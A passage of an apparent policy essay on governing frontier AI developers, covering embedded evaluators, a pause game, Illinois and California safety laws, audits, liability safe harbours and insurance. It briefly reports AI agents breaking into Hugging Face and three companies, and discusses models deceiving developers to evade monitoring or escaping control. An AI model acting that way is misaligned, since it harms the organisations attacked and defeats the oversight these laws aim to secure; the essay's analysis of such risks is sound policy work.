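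Amodei's plan for evaluators to work inside Anthropic could still be valuable. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Under the plan, Anthropic would give evaluators desks, badges, company computers and access comparable to that of its risk teams. They could publish their conclusions without the company's approval. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but couldn't remove findings for being unfavourable.

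Amodei compares this arrangement to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank examiners probably helped small institutions with their Year 2000 repairs, but they could issue orders and fines. An evaluator at Anthropic can only publish its findings, so the arrangement depends on others reacting to them.

In October, Anthropic agreed that METR would evaluate its models and safety practices. According to UNN, METR published a finding the following month that AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. This suggests that evaluators can obtain and publish important facts. OpenAI made the same commitment, but thezvi reported that neither company was giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

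Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, which was also true of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its original form.

OpenAI's internal checks have a similar limit, because the bodies responsible for them are part of the organisation whose progress they might have to slow. Its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether a model is safe enough to advance to the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions.

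### The cost of slowing down alone

Developers mostly say competition keeps them from doing more. Amodei writes that commercial incentives can create a race to the bottom on safety. On the day his second essay was published, OpenAI said in a statement that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind their rivals.

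To see how common standards could help, suppose that pausing would save a developer $2 billion in expected losses from accidents, but would cost it $4 billion in lost business if its rivals carried on and $1 billion if they paused too. The developer would then pause if it thought the others were more than two-thirds likely to do so. In this case an agreement could work without penalties, as long as each developer could check that the others were keeping to it.

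Now suppose that a developer could win $3 billion of the others' business by carrying on while they paused. Pausing would then cost it more than the $2 billion it saves, so it would break the agreement even if it were certain that everyone else was keeping to it. Only a penalty of more than $1 billion would change its mind. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that makes a similar distinction. In one of the preprint's scenarios, both sides would like to pause but fear that the other won't, and in another both race. The larger the advantage the winner expects, the harder it is to reach an agreement.

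The two companies' proposals fit these two cases. OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits among themselves. Amodei wants a law, and writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. OpenAI's proposal would be enough only in the first case, and even there verification is a problem. Diario TI notes that the proposal names nobody to verify the limits and sets no consequence for exceeding them. OpenAI would measure progress partly by how well a model predicts text, using its own internal code, so outsiders couldn't confirm the figures. A limit on the speed of self-improvement would be even harder to check. According to The New Indian Express, a data centre training a successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

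Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to slow down may be breaking it. Congress removed a similar obstacle in 1998, when it let competitors work together on Year 2000 repairs. So far, the developers' plans have moved toward shared standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This pressure is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but his evidence is his own experience. The pressure should work best for practices that recruits can see and that cost companies little. Amodei thinks any developer can have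 some of this influence but the leading one has the most, and he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the race.

Events in autumn 2026 were a small test of whether one developer's restraint would lead another to follow. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi judged that Anthropic already had the strongest model on the market. He suggested that Anthropic respond by releasing nothing more powerful until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released its next model or another company caught up. Anthropic would have lost unusually little by waiting. It released its next Mythos model on 9 November, eight days before OpenAI released its replacement. Anthropic may have thought that another rival had caught up by then, but the companies had no agreement, so it didn't have to explain its decision.

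## What laws, lawsuits and insurers have changed at AI developers

Until recently, an AI developer could abandon its own safety policy without breaking any law written for AI. California, New York and Illinois now require the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, though they still let each developer decide most of what the framework contains.

### State laws that enforce a developer's own policy

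In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made some developers liable for harm their models caused. A year later he signed SB 53, which its sponsor, Scott Wiener, described as "more focused on transparency" (quoted by the Institute for Law & AI).

California was the first state to pass a law specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report on new models. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek penalties if they don't comply, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025).

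New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The three laws are very similar, except that Illinois also requires audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2027 these developers must register with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. From January 2028 they must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously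 injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

The framework must also cover models that a developer uses only internally, and the developer must send the agency a summary of the risks from those models, normally every three months. Covering internal use is helpful because no customer was using the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

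The law still leaves the hardest decisions to the developer. A framework has to describe the developer's capability thresholds and safeguards, but the law doesn't set a minimum for either. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can fine a developer that promised to stop training when a model passes a particular test and then carried on, but a violation would be much harder to prove if the developer had promised only to consider appropriate measures. This gives developers a reason to make vaguer promises, even though the law makes precise ones more reliable.

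The fines are small for companies of this size. Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue. A $1 million fine isn't enough by itself to make a developer follow its framework if doing so would cost $10 million. Bad publicity could add to the pressure, as it did for banks that received formal Year 2000 orders.

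### Which incidents developers must report

Google took four months to tell the public that one of its models had broken into three companies during a test. The Illinois law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, but it probably wouldn't have required Google to report the break-ins.

The law counts four things as critical safety incidents. The first two are death or injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury caused by the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out the deception. A break-in that injured nobody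 and didn't involve deceiving the developer doesn't seem to fit any of the four, although such break-ins were the main warnings of 2026.

The reports are also confidential. Illinois exempts them from its freedom of information law, and its first annual summary, which will be anonymous, isn't due until January 2029. California's SB 53 has a similar exemption. Confidentiality may encourage developers to report more, since companies kept quiet about Year 2000 faults when they feared that customers would use the information against them. But other developers can't learn much from confidential reports, and the public can't easily tell whether companies are filing them.

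### Audits, and who may carry them out

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but can forbid the auditor to take notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

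The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which doesn't define the phrase. Bank regulators had trouble with a very similar phrase in 1999, when they had to decide whether a bank's testing was "substantially complete". A more worrying precedent is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, in which auditors certified management practices and researchers found no significant effect on accidents or emissions. An Illinois auditor will likewise check mainly whether the developer followed its own procedures. However, the state can fine a developer for breaking them, while the chemical industry's association never fined a member for violations in the years before certification that researchers studied.

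In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the quality of AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires a developer to have an audit. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from checking compliance with the state's AI laws from January 2029. Auditors can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the developer in the previous 12 months. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described them as "effectively super-auditors", able to assess whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum.

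Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, said the industry couldn't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The Senate committee had made almost the same complaint about companies' Year 2000 surveys. But California's laws improve assessments only for developers that choose an audit or must get one under another law.

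The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it argued that California would be creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. A national rule would also bind OpenAI's rivals, which is consistent with its complaint that pausing alone is expensive. Such a rule might also replace a growing number of state laws, so OpenAI could gain from it even if it were no stricter than California's.

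### Deadlines that moved in opposite directions

Days after signing the two bills, Newsom ordered state officials to meet some of the bills' deadlines about a year early. According to Mondaq, his order also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" verified by the government. The order followed a summer of incidents at AI developers. However, a governor can speed up his own officials more easily than he can speed up an industry.

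The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire. The duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. The EU moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Firms that had prepared for the original dates had therefore spent money earlier than they needed to.

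The postponement didn't affect the main duties of frontier developers. Since August 2025 the Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document them. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million, far more than any penalty in the Illinois law.

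### Effects so far

The most visible result of these laws is that developers publish more documentation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows that the company responded to new legal requirements, but not that it changed how it trains or tests models.

OpenAI and Anthropic attributed their costly decisions of 2026 to incidents, test results or precaution. No order under these laws prompted any of the pauses or delays, though the threat of stricter laws may have influenced them, as Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model would predict. Any changes developers make because of the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry cannot be credited to the state laws either, since that agency enforces federal law.

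Many of the duties are also very new or haven't taken effect. The first Illinois audits should provide better evidence, because each auditor has to describe material departures from the law and can recommend corrections. Readers can then check the next year's report to see whether the developer made those corrections.

### What lawsuits can reach

Lawsuits seem to have had more effect on harms that a family can trace to a particular chatbot. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. Character.AI, which faced similar suits, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025 and agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026.

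The timing suggests that the suits contributed to these changes, but the companies also faced intense publicity from the suits and pressure from lawmakers at the same time. Liability works relatively well in cases like these, because the families knew which product was involved and the conversations left a written record. Victims of a cyberattack by an AI agent, however, might not know whom to sue if the attack passed through several companies' systems.

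The state safety laws don't make such a suit easier. Only state authorities can enforce the Illinois law, and a victim can't sue a developer just for violating it. But the law leaves existing rights to sue in place, so it adds to developers' liability.

The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive intended to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press. A separate directive on product liability applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Under that directive, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

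This removes the uncertainty about how much care a court will demand, which Kolstad and colleagues showed could make firms do too little. Some uncertainty remains because a court still has to decide what makes an AI model defective. The directive is too recent to have produced much evidence about how developers respond.

### A safe harbour for the largest harms

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would exempt developers from liability for a "critical harm" they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The bill defines a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, resulting from a frontier model helping someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or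 itself doing something that would be a crime if a human did it.

OpenAI backed the bill. Anthropic opposed it, and an Anthropic official called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Fortune (2026).

The bill's threshold means that a careless developer would get no protection if its model did $900 million of damage, but might owe nothing if the damage reached $1 billion. In the earlier example, a $10 million repair lowers the chance of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 0.5%, so full liability makes the repair worth $15 million to the developer. Under the safe harbour, the developer could publish a protocol that doesn't mention the repair, follow it, and escape liability as long as a court didn't find the developer reckless. It would then save $10 million by not making the repair, at least if it would suffer little of the harm itself.

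A supporter could answer that lawsuits over enormous harms don't deter developers much anyway, because developers couldn't pay the damages. That argument is good for a $100 billion catastrophe but weaker for a $1 billion one, which the largest developers can afford. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries, though that case didn't concern safety.

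A better argument for the bill is that nobody knows how much testing a court would expect for a new kind of model, and a safe harbour gives developers a clear standard. Developers might also do more testing and disclosure to qualify. But the protocol only needs a high-level summary of the developer's tests and safeguards, and an "illustrative summary" of what the developer may do if a model crosses a threshold. The bill doesn't require an outside audit. These requirements resemble the low minimum in Kolstad and colleagues' model, but the bill also makes compliance a full defence. Together, the low minimum and the full defence remove much of the reason to do more than the bill requires.

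Congress was more careful in its 1998 Year 2000 disclosure law, which protected firms' statements about their faults but left them liable for the faults themselves. A similar law for AI could encourage developers to share test results without excusing the harm their models cause. California's SB 813 offers some protection to developers that agree to outside audits, which Mondaq says can help mitigate their liability. How much it encourages real safety work will depend on how demanding the audits are and how much weight courts give them.

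### Insurers as inspectors

If developers face liability, many will buy insurance against it. This can make them less careful because the insurer pays for the harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the same example, a fully insured developer that pays a fixed premium gains nothing from the repair. But if the insurer can check the repair and lowers the premium by the $15 million it expects to save, the developer will spend the $10 million.

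Mandatory insurance could also help with judgment-proof developers. Without insurance, a developer with $200 million in assets would gain only $3 million from making the repair. If the law required it to insure against the full $1 billion, and the insurer priced the risk accurately, it would gain $15 million, the same as a richer company.

Insurers sometimes try to reduce risks as well as price them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) describes American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what the engineers find. Car insurers tested how well cars protected people in crashes long before the federal road safety agency did, and lobbied for mandatory airbags. Trout works for a company that helps insurers price and cover AI risks, so he has a stake in the idea, but he also gives examples of insurers that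 made things worse.

Trout argues that insurers can reduce harm most where other pressures on the firm are weak. Customers already punish a company whose product often fails them, but they have less influence over a rare catastrophe that mainly hurts strangers. Research on pollution insurance fits this distinction. Insurance seems to have reduced the harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but it sometimes increased the damage from frequent, minor pollution or reduced it only slightly.

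Even then, the insurer needs a reason to pay for inspections. It is more likely to inspect a few large customers than thousands of small ones, and industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Specialist insurers tend to do better than general ones. Mutuals also tend to do better, because their policyholders own them and benefit directly from fewer accidents.

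Competition between insurers can weaken prevention, because an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival that did not pay for the work and can charge a lower premium. Insurers also struggle to control harms that appear decades later, such as those from asbestos, and attacks by people who change their methods.

The law also affects how liability insurers save money. They can prevent harm, or they can make their customers harder to sue, for instance by helping them keep damaging information out of court. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. This leaves less to argue about in court, so preventing harm becomes a better investment for the insurer.

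### The lesson from cyber insurance

American officials once had similar hopes for insurance against hacking. They wanted insurers to learn from claims which protections worked and to offer discounts to customers who adopted them. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security invited experts to discuss how to expand the market. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but did little to make customers more secure.

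Most insurers sent out long questionnaires instead of inspecting customers' systems. A company could truthfully say it used encryption even if it had set it up badly. Because insurers couldn't easily tell good security from bad, most based their prices on revenue and industry, so a customer that spent more on security had little reason to expect a lower premium.

Insurers also lacked good data. Many companies didn't report attacks, and attackers changed their methods, so one year's claims were a poor guide to the next year's. A sudden rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry and led to large price increases. Some insurers may have avoided collecting detailed information about attacks because people suing their customers might obtain it.

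Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be worse for AI, because the technology changes quickly and an insurer would find a model harder to assess than an ordinary computer network. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. They conclude that governments should require audits, tests and incident reports without waiting for insurers to do so. Congress did not pass a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cybersecurity incidents until 2022, a decade after the Homeland Security meeting.

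Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price each developer's technical risk, but replies that AI insurers could also insist on particular safeguards. Cyber insurers, for example, have refused to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Schwarcz and Wolff answer that cyber insurers have had trouble checking whether customers use these protections properly. Requiring a well-understood protection is probably still better than nothing. Such requirements would do less for alignment, because nobody yet knows which measures to require.

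Trout also argues that crude premiums have some value. If they rise with the scale of a developer's business, they make it more expensive to release a risky product widely, even if they don't reward better testing. This is true, but such premiums would slow a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size.

### Exclusions and compulsory cover

Insurers seem more inclined to avoid AI risks than to inspect them. Schwarcz and Wolff report that some want to exclude certain AI risks from their ordinary policies, while others sell new policies for them. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, found that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable and raised difficulties on five more. CSIS considers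 the lack of information the most fundamental problem, because insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist.

Like the Year 2000 exclusions, insurers' AI exclusions can make a firm more careful, unless it has too few assets to pay a court judgment. But they also mean that no insurer is watching the risk.

The new state laws could supply some of the missing information. From 2028, insurers will be able to read the published Illinois audits, and they could ask to see the full versions before offering cover. The confidential incident reports will be less useful because insurers will get only the anonymous summaries.

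Trout doesn't expect voluntary insurance to do much about catastrophic AI risks. He proposes making the few leading developers buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, from an insurer with a strong financial rating. They couldn't use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it would have little reason to challenge the parent's decisions. Insurers could more easily meet a broader requirement for, say, $100 million of cover with many exclusions, but Trout thinks it would do little to improve safety.

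The larger requirement would be hard to meet. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year. Cover of $300 million would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million at typical cyber insurance rates. He expects nobody would offer more than about $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make insurance companies create a joint pool if the developers don't.

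A mutual could bring in engineers from the developers, which would reduce the shortage of expertise but also put the developers in charge of their own inspector. A similar arrangement worked in the nuclear industry, but there it had the backing of a strong regulator and competition between utilities was limited, while AI developers compete fiercely. Trout himself warns that an insurer covering every leading developer could keep claims low by discouraging any of them from raising the standard of safety, because courts applying a negligence rule tend to judge a firm against normal practice in its industry. Strict liability would remove that incentive, but lawmakers would have to do the opposite of granting the safe harbour that OpenAI supported.
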